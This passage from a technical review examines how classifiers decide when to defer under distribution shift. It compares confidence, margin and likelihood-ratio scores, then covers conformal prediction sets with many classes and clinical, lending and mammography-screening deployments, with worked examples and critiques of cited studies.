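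A possible cause is that pretraining on satellite images makes an encoder's features too stable. Under corruption, the overall arrangement of the images in feature space changed less for the satellite encoders than for the others, and their confidence depended less on how far an image's features had moved. If the features barely change when cloud is added, the classifier that uses them is unlikely to become less confident. However, the evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders that also differ in size and architecture, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the fewest confident errors.

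Lehmann and colleagues either fixed the answer rate at 90% or averaged over all answer rates. Both methods require the threshold to change with the data, so these experiments do not directly test a threshold set before the shift. When they write that "coverage is near total" at the highest cloud level, they appear to mean cloud cover, not answer rate. The accuracy of 0.15 is for all images, answered or not.

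### Ranking by margin

If confidence ranks errors badly, another score may do better with the same classifier. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, propose the margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest:

m = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎

Confidence depends on all K logits, while the margin depends only on the top two. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one image logits of 8 and 3 for its top two classes and 2 for each of the rest. The margin is 5, but the confidence is only 0.29 because the other 998 classes take up most of the probability. For a second image, the top two logits are 8 and 7.5 and the rest are 0. The margin is only 0.5, but the confidence is 0.52. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the network would classify the second image, where the top two classes are nearly tied, and defer on the first, where the top class is clearly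 ahead.

With two classes, confidence and margin always rank inputs in the same order. With more classes, changing the temperature can change the confidence ranking but not the margin ranking. Liang and colleagues prove that the confidence ranking becomes the margin ranking as the temperature approaches zero. They also tested a geometric version of the margin, which divides each class's logit by the length of that class's weight vector before taking the difference. The two versions performed similarly in most tests.

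The table compares scores on fixed classifiers. Each cell gives the average error rate, in percent, first over answer rates up to 10% and then over all answer rates (the AURC). The distance score ranks images or reviews by how close their logits are to those of known examples.

| Test data | K | Confidence | Margin | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 1,000 | 3.20 / 3.38 | 0.16 / 2.39 | 0.99 / 4.58 |
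| ImageNet, clean and corrupted | 1,000 | 4.52 / 5.93 | 0.24 / 4.77 | 1.22 / 6.78 |
| ImageNet, clean and unknown objects | 1,000 | 13.1 / 12.6 | 1.04 / 11.7 | 1.18 / 10.8 |
| Wildlife cameras, old locations | 178 | 1.45 / 10.0 | 1.63 / 10.2 | 6.40 / 15.3 |
| Wildlife cameras, old and new locations | 178 | 1.38 / 10.1 | 1.84 / 10.0 | 8.16 / 10.7 |
| Amazon reviews, old reviewers | 5 | 1.14 / 12.3 | 1.11 / 12.5 | 12.1 / 18.2 |
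| Amazon reviews, old and new reviewers | 5 | 1.88 / 14.0 | 1.83 / 14.2 | 16.1 / 20.1 |

On ImageNet, the margin was far better than confidence at low answer rates, but shift was not the main reason. The margin's AURC was 0.99 percentage points lower on clean images and 1.16 points lower when corrupted images were added. These results are for EVA, which belongs to a family that Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident on clean images. In such a network, the many small probabilities of unlikely classes may distort confidence, as in the example above. On the wildlife pictures and reviews, margin and confidence were about equally good, with or without the shift.

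This limits Rabanser and Papernot's finding that temperature scaling barely affects ranking. The margin gives the same order as confidence at a temperature near zero, and on EVA that order differed greatly from the order at T = 1. Temperature could therefore affect ranking in some large networks, even if the best temperature for calibration is not the best for ranking.

About a quarter of the photographs in that test set show unknown objects, which belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so any answer on them is wrong. Liang and colleagues call this label shift, although the term usually means a change in class frequencies. Ranking by confidence placed many of these photographs near the top. Ranking by the margin did much better, perhaps because an unknown object often resembles several known classes about equally.

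Distance worked well for unknown objects but poorly for the other tests. Unfamiliar images are not always harder to classify than familiar ones. Liang and colleagues cite Cattelan and Silva's *On Selective Classification under Distribution Shift* (2023), which also found that scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were not good enough for deferral. Cattelan and Silva proposed fixes that use additional data.

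Training a network to defer did not reliably solve the problem. Liang and colleagues compared the margin with SelectiveNet, which learns a deferral score along with the classifier. The two performed similarly on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but on ImageNet the margin and ordinary confidence both outperformed SelectiveNet.

### Ranking by likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, ask what the best possible score would be. They treat deferral as a test between two hypotheses, that the prediction is right and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best score is the ratio

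s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

No other score lets through fewer errors while deferring the same share of correct predictions. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order is equally good.

The best ranking, which orders inputs by this ratio, stays the same under covariate shift. Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier is right on input x, and q(x) the density of inputs in the target data. Then p_c(x) is proportional to q(x)r(x) and p_w(x) to q(x)(1 − r(x)). Dividing p_c(x) by p_w(x) cancels q(x) and leaves a constant times r(x)/(1 − r(x)). The ranking therefore depends only on r(x), which covariate shift leaves unchanged. The error rate at a given threshold still changes with the mix of inputs, as the example with sharp and blurred images showed.

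A ranking failure under pure covariate shift must therefore come from a poor estimate of r(x). The estimate is likely to be worst for inputs that were rare or absent in training. Heng and Soh prove that confidence is an optimal score if it equals r(x) for every input, and that the margin is also optimal if, in addition, the classes below the top two have very little probability. Requiring confidence to equal r(x) for every input is much stronger than requiring top-class calibration, which even a constant confidence can satisfy.

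They also build scores from distances between feature vectors, using training examples that the classifier got right and ones it got wrong. For a new input, let u be the distance to the k-th nearest correct example and v the distance to the k-th nearest wrong one. The score is

s = log v − log u

An input at distance u = 2 from the correct examples and v = 6 from the wrong ones scores ln(6/2) ≈ 1.10, while one at distances 2 and 2.2 scores 0.10. The score approximates the likelihood ratio because the density of examples around a point is roughly proportional to 1/uᵈ, where d is the number of feature dimensions, so the ratio of the two densities rises with v/u. Heng and Soh average the log distances over the k nearest examples, which worked better than using the k-th distance alone.

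A second version uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features vary in each direction. It measures the distance to class averages computed separately for examples the model classified correctly and those it got wrong. This score is optimal if both groups follow Gaussian distributions. Heng and Soh also combine two scores, such as a distance score and the margin, by adding a multiple of one to the other, so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

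The scores' designers tested them on vision and language tasks under covariate shift, in experiments that included CLIP. These scores consistently outperformed existing ones, and the margin generally beat confidence. The method could be limited when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, because few wrong examples remain to measure distances from. The examples also still come from the source data, so the estimates may be poor for the kinds of input that a shift introduces.

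### When distance adds nothing

Gogulapati found no benefit on clean CIFAR-10 images from a simpler distance score, which measures how far an image's features are from the average for correctly classified images in the predicted class. Gogulapati compared this score with confidence, entropy, and logistic regressions that combine the signals. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random error.

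| Score | AUROC | AURC | Answer rate at 5% target | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 84.8% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 0.0185 | 62.0% | 1.65% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 0.0086 | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| All three | 0.881 | 0.0136 | 80.6% | 2.21% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse, especially among the most confident predictions. The top half of the ranking contained 8 errors with entropy and 34 with the three-signal combination. With only 250 calibration images, neither distance nor the three-signal combination could be guaranteed to meet the 5% target at any answer rate.

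This does not contradict Heng and Soh, because Gogulapati's score measures distance only to correct examples, while theirs compares correct examples with wrong ones. The dataset may matter too, since on CIFAR-10 features may add little information about errors beyond what confidence provides. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its features. During training, it gained almost no advantage over confidence on CIFAR-10, but a large one on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 kinds of car.

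Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* results come from one training run and include no shifted images, so they do not show whether distance becomes useful after a shift. Lehmann and colleagues suggest feature-based scores as a remedy for confident errors, but in their own results the satellite encoders had both the most confident errors and the most stable features. Distance may therefore be least effective for these encoders, which need it most.

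### Which shifts leave the ranking usable

Confidence ranked errors about as well on the shifted wildlife pictures and reviews as on the originals, but much less well on satellite images under heavy cloud. The main difference may be the severity of the shift. New camera locations made up 84% of the larger wildlife test set, yet the AURC hardly changed. Heavy cloud cut average accuracy from 0.84 to 0.34. Lehmann and colleagues cite *EarthShift*, a 2026 benchmark of natural shifts in satellite images, in which performance fell by roughly 15 to 20%. That drop is closer to the one under their medium motion blur, where accuracy was 0.66, than to the one under heavy cloud.

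A small simulation by Liang and colleagues suggests why the severity of the shift matters. Four classes form clusters around the points (±0.71, ±0.71), and the class boundaries are the two axes. Moving each test point by up to 0.5 in each direction pushes some across a boundary, but most of these errors are still close to it and have small margins, so deferring the points with the smallest margins catches many of them. With moves of up to 2, a point that starts at the centre of its class can land 1.29 beyond the boundary, further in than the centre of the neighbouring class. Its margin is larger than that of a typical correct prediction, so a score based on the logits cannot identify it as an error. With these larger moves, the margin lost its advantage at high answer rates.

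Severity does not fully explain the different results, because ImageNet classifiers coped well with medium corruption, which affected 95% of the images in the mixed test set. With the margin as the confidence score, EVA's error rate averaged only 0.96% over answer rates up to 50%. But EVA is a very accurate network trained for ImageNet, while the satellite study put linear classifiers on frozen encoders. The studies also used different corruptions and different scores, and Lehmann and colleagues did not test the margin. Some of the confident errors they found might have had small margins, although with 10 to 45 classes there are fewer unlikely classes to distort confidence than on ImageNet.

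All of these results pool the classes, so they could miss failures confined to a few of them.

The experiments provide much less evidence about how well thresholds chosen before a shift work after it. Liang and colleagues tried every threshold on the test data and left the choice of a single one to future work. Rabanser and Papernot also let the threshold change with the target data, as did Lehmann and colleagues. These experiments therefore evaluate deferral with a perfectly chosen threshold for each answer rate, which an operator could set only with target data. Gogulapati fixed thresholds in advance but tested them only on clean images, and proposed as future work applying thresholds fitted on clean data to corrupted images without refitting them.

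## Deferral and prediction sets with many classes

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, as the earlier three-class example showed. A classifier may therefore defer different cases after scaling, even at the same answer rate. For example, a classifier with eleven classes might receive two cases, A and B. In case A, the top logit is 2, one rival class has a logit of 0, and the other nine logits are low enough to ignore. In case B, the top logit is 4.5 and all ten rivals have logits of 0.

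| Temperature | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | Deferred first |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | A |
| T = 2 | 0.73 | 0.49 | B |

Scaling doesn't change the predicted classes, but an operator with time to check only one of the two would then check B instead of A.

Confidence depends on how far the top class leads and on how many rivals it has. If the top logit leads r equal rivals by a gap g, the confidence s satisfies

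log(s / (1 − s)) = g/T − log r

Raising T shrinks the gap's contribution but not the rivals'. Case A gives 2/T and case B gives 4.5/T − 2.30, so their order flips at T ≈ 1.09. With a thousand classes, log r can reach 6.9, so the order can change much more.

*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) noted that temperature scaling can reorder labels across inputs, and found that temperature scaling made prediction sets smaller. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) states instead that temperature scaling does not change how inputs rank by confidence, which is true for two classes but not for eleven. Liang and colleagues add that logits have no natural scale. A researcher can therefore make a confidence score look better or worse at deferral by rescaling the logits, without changing the classifier's accuracy.

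Among calibrators that take only the confidence as input, a strictly increasing curve, such as a logistic curve fitted to whether each prediction is right, keeps the order of cases for any number of classes. Binning creates ties because every case in a bin gets the same value. If one bin runs from 0.85 to 0.95, cases A and B are tied at T = 1, and the system must answer both or neither at any threshold. With ten bins holding equal numbers of cases, the answer rate can only move in steps of ten percentage points unless the operator breaks ties by the original confidence. Histogram binning can also reverse the order of two bins if the higher-confidence bin has lower accuracy in the calibration set.

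### Deferral on ImageNet's thousand classes

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) is the largest measurement of deferral at 1,000 classes, covering 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. The best vision transformer (ViT) could classify 47% of images with 99% accuracy, or 80% with 95% accuracy, if it deferred the rest. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach either accuracy however many images it deferred, because too many of its most confident predictions were wrong.

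EfficientNet-V2-XL nevertheless had higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than a small ViT that stayed above 95% accuracy at every answer rate below 50%. An operator with a strict accuracy target could therefore pick the wrong model by comparing overall accuracy or AURC.

Temperature scaling usually improved the ranking, as measured by AUROC. The models that gained tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, while those with temperatures above 1 tended to get worse. This may be because, in the formula above, a low temperature gives the top class's lead more weight relative to the number of rivals. Liang and colleagues' margin, which did well on ImageNet, is the limiting case. Rabanser and Papernot saw little effect on CIFAR-100, but they used different networks as well as a different number of classes. An operator who wants calibrated probabilities and a good ranking can use one temperature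 for the probabilities and another for deferral.

Across all the models, better ranking tended to go with lower ECE (correlation −0.44), but the relation varied between families. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets and +0.76 among 28 XCiT models, so the XCiT models that ranked errors better were usually worse calibrated. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, improved both ranking and ECE more than any other training method Galil and colleagues compared.

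### Sorting messages into 77 or 150 intents

Customer-service systems sort messages into intents, such as "activate my card" or "refund not showing up". Rida (2026), in *TRACER*, trained small classifiers to imitate the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this task and deferred uncertain messages to Sonnet. The target was a minimum rate of agreement with Sonnet on the messages the classifier answered. One version defers when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. The other decides with a logistic regression on the two highest probabilities, the difference between them and the entropy. This second version answers every message if the classifier meets the target without deferring. Each cell below gives the answer rate, then the agreement with Sonnet on answered test messages.

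| Task | K | Target | Plain confidence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | 90% | 99.8% / 90.0% | 96.1% / 91.2% |
| Banking77 | 77 | 95% | 87.8% / 95.1% | 83.2% / 95.9% |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 95% | 98.4% / 95.1% | 100% / 93.0% |
| MNLI | 3 | 85–95% | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty of the task mattered far more here than the number of classes. Deferral by plain confidence worked on a task with 150 classes but failed on MNLI, which has three. MNLI involves classifying the logical relation between two sentences, and the frozen text encoder did not give the small classifiers enough information to learn it.

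The system using the combined score had higher agreement on Banking77 at the 95% target, which Rida takes as a sign that this score is better. But the system also answered fewer messages, which would raise agreement with either score. *Prototype-Based Selective Prediction for Multimodal Instruction Models* reports a clearer gain on CLINC150, where scores based on an input's distance to typical examples of each class consistently outperformed confidence.

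On CLINC150, the threshold also failed slightly without any deliberate shift. Agreement was 95.2% on the calibration messages, so the system answered everything, but agreement was only 93.0% on the test messages. The test messages may have been slightly harder, since Sonnet's accuracy was 93.1% on them and 94.4% on the training messages. On Banking77, Sonnet was more accurate on the test messages, and agreement there rose above its calibration level. The plain-confidence results are less informative about thresholds, because agreement was within 0.1 percentage points of the target in all three rows where that system deferred anything, as it would be if the threshold had been tuned on the test messages.

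The combined system's accuracy on the Banking77 test messages was 81.6%, despite 95.9% agreement with Sonnet, because Sonnet itself was correct on only 81.0% of them.

Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, also covers CLINC150 and Banking77, but with simulated confidence scores. The tests with real classifiers had 8 and 20 intents. Basu tried to guarantee a risk of at most 10% within each intent, but most intents had too little data. With eight intents, only the one with 167 calibration messages passed, while the other seven had between 32 and 78. With 20 intents, none passed, because the largest had only 16 messages. Basu estimates that an intent needs about 120 messages even if the classifier makes hardly any errors on it. For 150 intents, that would be 18,000 messages.

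The risk in these guarantees is the share of all messages that the classifier answers incorrectly, so the guarantees are weak when it answers few messages. With 20 intents and a 10% risk limit for all intents together, the best bounds allowed the classifier to answer 18.5% of messages. That limit would still hold if 54% of those answers were wrong.

### One threshold, a thousand classes

A single threshold for prediction sets controls only their average coverage, the share of sets that contain the true class, so easy classes can make up for hard ones. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) fitted one threshold on 50,000 ImageNet examples, aiming for 90% coverage. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. These differences appeared even though the data had not shifted and the calibration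 set was large.

The direct remedy is a separate threshold for each class. For a class with n calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the score at position

⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉

in order from lowest to highest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With eight examples, this is position nine, which does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and every set includes the class. Nine examples are enough for a finite threshold but not for a reliable one. With ten, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, and the chance that the class's true coverage is below 80% is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If each of a thousand classes had ten examples, about 107 of them would fall below 80%. The guarantee still holds, because it applies to the average over all the calibration sets that one might have drawn.

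Clustered thresholds are a compromise between one overall threshold and a separate threshold for each class. Ding and colleagues use part of the calibration data to describe each class by a few quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile. They group classes with similar quantiles using a standard clustering algorithm, then use the remaining data to set one threshold per group. Classes with too few examples to assign to a group get the overall threshold. If the score distributions within a group never differ by more than ε in cumulative probability, each class in the group has coverage of at least 90% minus ε.

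The table shows ImageNet results with one minus the class's probability as the score. The gap is the average distance of a class's coverage from 90%, in percentage points.

| Examples per class (average) | One threshold: gap / set size | Per class: gap / set size | Clustered: gap / set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 7.7 / 354.4 | 4.9 / 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.4 / 23.0 | 3.9 / 2.7 |
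| 50 | 5.3 / 1.9 | 3.4 / 5.1 | 3.1 / 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 2.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.7 |

The sets of 354 classes are so large because of the rule about nine examples. When a random sample averages ten examples per class, about a third of the classes get eight or fewer and so appear in every set. If class frequencies are unequal, the problem persists in larger samples. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 663 unevenly represented classes, per-class sets still averaged 149 classes at 50 examples per class, while clustered sets averaged 3.7 and had almost the same gap.

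Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten examples, and clustering when classes average about 20 to 75 examples. If even the rarest class has about 100, they consider per-class thresholds a good choice regardless of class imbalance. These recommendations assume that the calibration data resemble the data in use.

### Many classes and a shift together

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested prediction sets under distribution shift with CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They fitted thresholds on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and applied them to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same 1,000 classes. Their main method adds classes to the prediction set from the most probable down, as long as the total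 probability stays within the threshold.

With a target of 90%, overall set coverage on the sketches was about 86% for all three models, but it was zero in the worst classes. To check whether chance could explain this, Sharma and Dutta simulated 1,000 classes with 50 images each and a true coverage of exactly 90%. The lowest class fell below 70% in only 2.5% of the simulations. In the real test, more than a hundred classes (10 to 12%) were below 70%. They also report that 41 to 44% of classes were below 90%, but with 50 images per class, about 38% would be below 90% by chance.

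None of the repairs that work without target labels rescued the worst class. These are the results for CLIP:

| Thresholds | Data from the sketches | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Per class, from photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered, from photographs | None | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabelled drawings | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
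| Per class, from sketches | Labelled drawings | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

On new photographs, per-class thresholds raised coverage in the worst class from about 20% to between 52 and 55%. On sketches, they made the prediction sets larger without reducing the share of classes with coverage below 70%. The correlation between the thresholds each class required on photographs and on sketches was only 0.09 to 0.20. Some of that mismatch must be noise, since each threshold is based on a few dozen images at most.

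Conf-OT adjusts the scores of the photographs and the unlabelled sketches together so that the frequencies of the predicted classes match those in the calibration data. This nearly restored overall coverage and roughly halved the average shortfall per class. Treating the model's own predictions on the sketches as labels did much worse than no correction, leaving 36 to 57% of classes below 70% coverage, because those predictions are wrong most often in the classes that need the most correction. Raising the overall coverage target to 99.9% brought coverage for CLIP's worst class to only 31%, with sets averaging 453 classes.

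Labelled sketches raised the worst class to 75%, which is above the level that chance alone could explain in a valid method. This requires the per-class labelling described earlier.

### Why classes fail, and what K has to do with it

The failing classes are mostly those the model no longer recognises. The prediction set contained the true class 97 to 99% of the time when the model's top prediction was right, but only 65 to 75% of the time when it was wrong. Each class's coverage on sketches correlated at about 0.7 with its accuracy on sketches, though the correlation is stronger because both were measured on the same drawings. Accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs each correlated with coverage on sketches at less than 0.2, so an operator could not have used them to identify the weak classes in advance.

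The largest SigLIP model raised accuracy on sketches from 66% to 73%, but 11% of its classes were still below the 70% floor. Models trained on six different collections each had 10 to 15% of classes below the floor. The two most accurate of the six on photographs had the smallest and largest shares of failing classes, at 10.2% and 14.5%, so higher accuracy on photographs did not reliably prevent failures. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) also found frequent shortfalls in individual classes on iNaturalist with conventionally trained classifiers, even though the calibration data were balanced by class.

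Classes can also fail in datasets with far fewer than a thousand classes. On Food-101, which covers 101 dishes, hardly any classes failed on clean photographs. After heavy blurring, 52% of classes fell below the chance floor for OpenCLIP, 18% for SigLIP and 1% for CLIP. On photographs of 196 car models, CLIP's worst class had 18% coverage even without any shift. More classes create more chances for one to fail, but these tests suggest that the underlying cause is uneven difficulty.

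In a further experiment, Sharma and Dutta changed the number of classes while keeping the model and the true classes fixed. They calibrated on 250 class names, then added 750 others that were never the right answer. Coverage fell from 90% to about 78–80% when the score was one minus the class's probability, but by at most 3.7 percentage points with the cumulative score from the main test. The added names take probability away from every existing class, so some true classes fall below the probability cutoff. The cumulative score changes less because most of the added names rank below the true class.

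A fixed confidence threshold for deferral should be vulnerable in the same way, though Sharma and Dutta did not test one. Suppose a prediction has confidence 0.80 and new class names increase the softmax denominator by a quarter. Confidence drops to 0.80/1.25 = 0.64, so a system with a threshold of 0.70 now defers a case it used to answer, although the picture and the predicted class are the same.

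### From prediction sets to single answers

Prediction sets have uses that deferral lacks, such as generating clarifying questions. In *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024), the message "Is my card denied anywhere?" produced a set of two intents, and a language model used them to write a question asking whether the card was declined or not working. This is only practical when the set is small, and CLIP's sets on the sketches averaged 27 classes.

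When prediction sets fail for a class, deferral sometimes has to fail too. In Sharma and Dutta's main method, every non-empty set contains the model's top prediction. If the sets for images of a class never contain the true class, the top prediction is wrong for every one of those images with a non-empty set, and no deferral threshold can produce a right answer for them. Empty sets were rare, at 1 to 2% of drawings for OpenCLIP and SigLIP. High coverage implies much less about single answers, because a class can appear in 90% of long sets without ever being the top prediction.

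Zero coverage for a class also doesn't show whether deferral would catch the errors, because coverage is the same whether the model makes them with low or high confidence. Suppose a model sees 50 water jugs and 50 pitchers and calls all of them pitchers with confidence 0.5. It misses every water jug, but its confidence is calibrated, and with a threshold of 0.7 it defers on all 100 images. If its confidence were 0.9, it would answer on all of them at the same threshold and get half wrong.

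The two measures also group cases differently. Class coverage groups them by true class, so all the water jugs in the example count together. The operator of a deferral system sees only the answer "pitcher", which is wrong half the time even though the model recognises every pitcher. Pooling results across classes hides failures in both settings. If a thousand classes are equally common and a system answers them equally often, a 5% error rate could mean that it is wrong every time on 50 of them.

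Sharma and Dutta ran one direct test of deferral on the sketches. When a model answers only if its prediction set contains a single class, set coverage on the inputs it answers is the same as accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on all sketches | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48% | 18% | 89% |
| OpenCLIP | 56% | 29% | 91% |
| SigLIP | 66% | 41% | 92% |

Confidence was about as good a signal for deferral as prediction-set size. At the same answer rates, deferring the drawings with the lowest confidence gave set coverage within about one percentage point of that from deferring by set size, and slightly higher accuracy. Ranking by confidence therefore remained useful with a thousand classes and a large change in style, even though coverage had collapsed in many individual classes.

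The threshold for the single-class rule was also set in advance, using photographs. It was not chosen to reach a particular accuracy, so the test cannot show whether a target accuracy would have held on drawings. Sharma and Dutta do not break down the drawings the model answered by class, and a few classes could account for most of the remaining errors.

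## Deferral studies on clinical data and language models

Most research on deferral in medicine tests systems on stored records of patients whose outcomes are already known. Researchers can then count every error, including those on patients the system would have cleared, but they can't see how doctors would respond to the system. A few studies have instead observed systems in use.

### Intensive-care records

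Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested deferral on existing intensive-care records paired with chest X-rays. Their models made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of 25 conditions, rather than choosing one of 25 classes. The system deferred the predictions with the highest entropy, which for two outcomes are also those with the lowest confidence. Training and test patients came from the same collection, so the study includes no distribution shift and no refitting on target labels.

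Their main model had an average AUROC of 0.739, which here is the chance that it ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The AUROC on answered cases, averaged over deferral thresholds, was lower, at 0.705, although deferral should improve the predictions that remain. Temperature scaling left it at 0.705, because it cannot change this measure when there are only two outcomes. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the drop to severe miscalibration that is not visible in the overall ECE of 2.1%. ECE averaged 49% among patients who had the condition and 9% among those who did not.

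Those two figures don't show miscalibration, because they group patients by their true outcome. The constructed model below is perfectly calibrated.

| Predicted probability | Patients | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 700 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 |

By the same measure, its ECE would be 68% among patients with the condition and 6% among the rest. Deferring the 100 patients at 0.50 cuts the error rate from 8.4% to 3.8%, but AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.69 because the deferred group contains the sick patients who were easiest to tell apart from healthy ones. AUROC can therefore fall after deferral even when the model is well calibrated and deferral works as intended.

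The clinical worry remains, however, because the system in the example answers "no" for all 34 sick patients it does not defer, and a 3.8% error rate makes that easy to overlook.

### Clearing patients when a disease outcome becomes rarer

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted such patients directly in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They took models trained on one collection of lung-cancer patients and ran them on another, where a smaller share died within two years (28 of 123 usable patients, or 22.8%). For each patient, the system builds a prediction set from two classes, "dies" and "survives". It releases a patient without review only if the set contains "survives" alone, and sends everyone else to a doctor.

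One model used clinical data and the other used measurements from scans. Each of 200 random splits used the labels of 31 target patients to correct the predicted probabilities for the new death rate, by adding one constant to the log-odds. It used another 31 patients to set the thresholds for 90% set coverage, and the remaining 61 to test the result.

| Model | Thresholds | Sent to review | Share of deaths released |
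|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | One, no correction | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical | One, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical | One per class | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Scans | One, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Scans | One per class | 98.0% | 1.9% |

For the clinical model, the correction more than halved the number of reviews and barely changed overall coverage (91.7% before, 91.0% after). But the corrected system released 39% of the patients who went on to die. High overall coverage doesn't rule this out, because all the incorrect prediction sets could belong to patients who die. With a death rate of 22.8%, 90% overall coverage guarantees only 1 − 0.10/0.228 = 56% coverage among those patients.

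Separate thresholds avoided most of these releases by sending nearly everyone to review. A finite threshold at 90% coverage requires at least nine deaths among the calibration patients, but the 31 patients included only 7.1 on average, so in most splits the system could not release anyone.

Scarce labels are only part of the problem. When Li and colleagues used 61 patients for calibration, only 1% of splits had fewer than nine deaths, yet the system still sent 85% of patients to review and released 6.6% of those who died. The clinical model may rank patients too poorly. With one corrected threshold, it released 57.5% of all patients and 39% of those who died. Choosing the same share of patients at random would have released about 57.5% of those who died.

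A method that assumes pure label shift did even worse with the scan model. It sent only 8% of patients to review and released 84.5% of those who died. With the clinical model, the same method sent everyone to review. All these figures come from 28 deaths reused in many splits, so they are better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it would happen elsewhere.

### Recalibrating every year

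Data can also drift over time within a single deployment. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied this in lending, not medicine, by replaying 1.35 million loans in the order they were issued. A model trained on loans from before 2010 predicted default, a two-class task, for each year from 2010 to 2018. Each year, one policy refitted an isotonic calibrator on the previous year's labelled loans, and another retrained the model on the previous three years of loans.

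| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5% | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6% | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5% | 0.031 |
| Retrain once, recalibrate twice | 0.641 | 3.2% | 0.029 |

Recalibration corrected the level of the probabilities about as well as retraining did, but only retraining improved the ranking. Volatility is the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUROC and ECE. Rahman and Tabassum conclude that yearly recalibration can make a system less stable, perhaps because a flexible calibrator fits patterns specific to a single year.

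The evidence for this is weak because the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.033 to 0.078 without updates, 0.036 to 0.118 with yearly recalibration). The first interval does not contain its estimate of 0.032, probably because the method for computing it shuffles the years. The policy in the last row looks good partly because the researchers chose its settings using the same nine years. The replay also treats each year's defaults as known by the following year, although many borrowers default later than that.

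The study has no deferral rule, so it does not show how yearly recalibration would affect a fixed threshold.

### Systems in use

Breast-cancer screening provides the largest body of evidence from working systems. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, observed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged examinations it classified as clearly normal, warned radiologists when they had read a highly suspicious one as normal, and left the rest to their judgement. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. After adjustment for differences between the groups, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without, and recalled women for further tests at a similar rate.

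Radiologists still read the 57% of examinations that the software tagged as normal, so the cancers they found there give an estimate of what full automation would have missed. They found 45 in 262,055 examinations, or 0.17 per 1,000. The rate was 0.13 per 1,000 where at least one radiologist used the software and 0.23 where neither did. The lower rate may be because radiologists who saw the tag looked less carefully, although the numbers are small and the groups differed in other ways. These counts exclude cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

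A Spanish trial led by Elías-Cabot came closer to real deferral, because examinations that the software rated low-risk counted as normal without a human reading. For comparison, radiologists also read all 31,301 women's examinations in the standard way, including those the software had cleared. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the software cut the reading workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Both rose with standard digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

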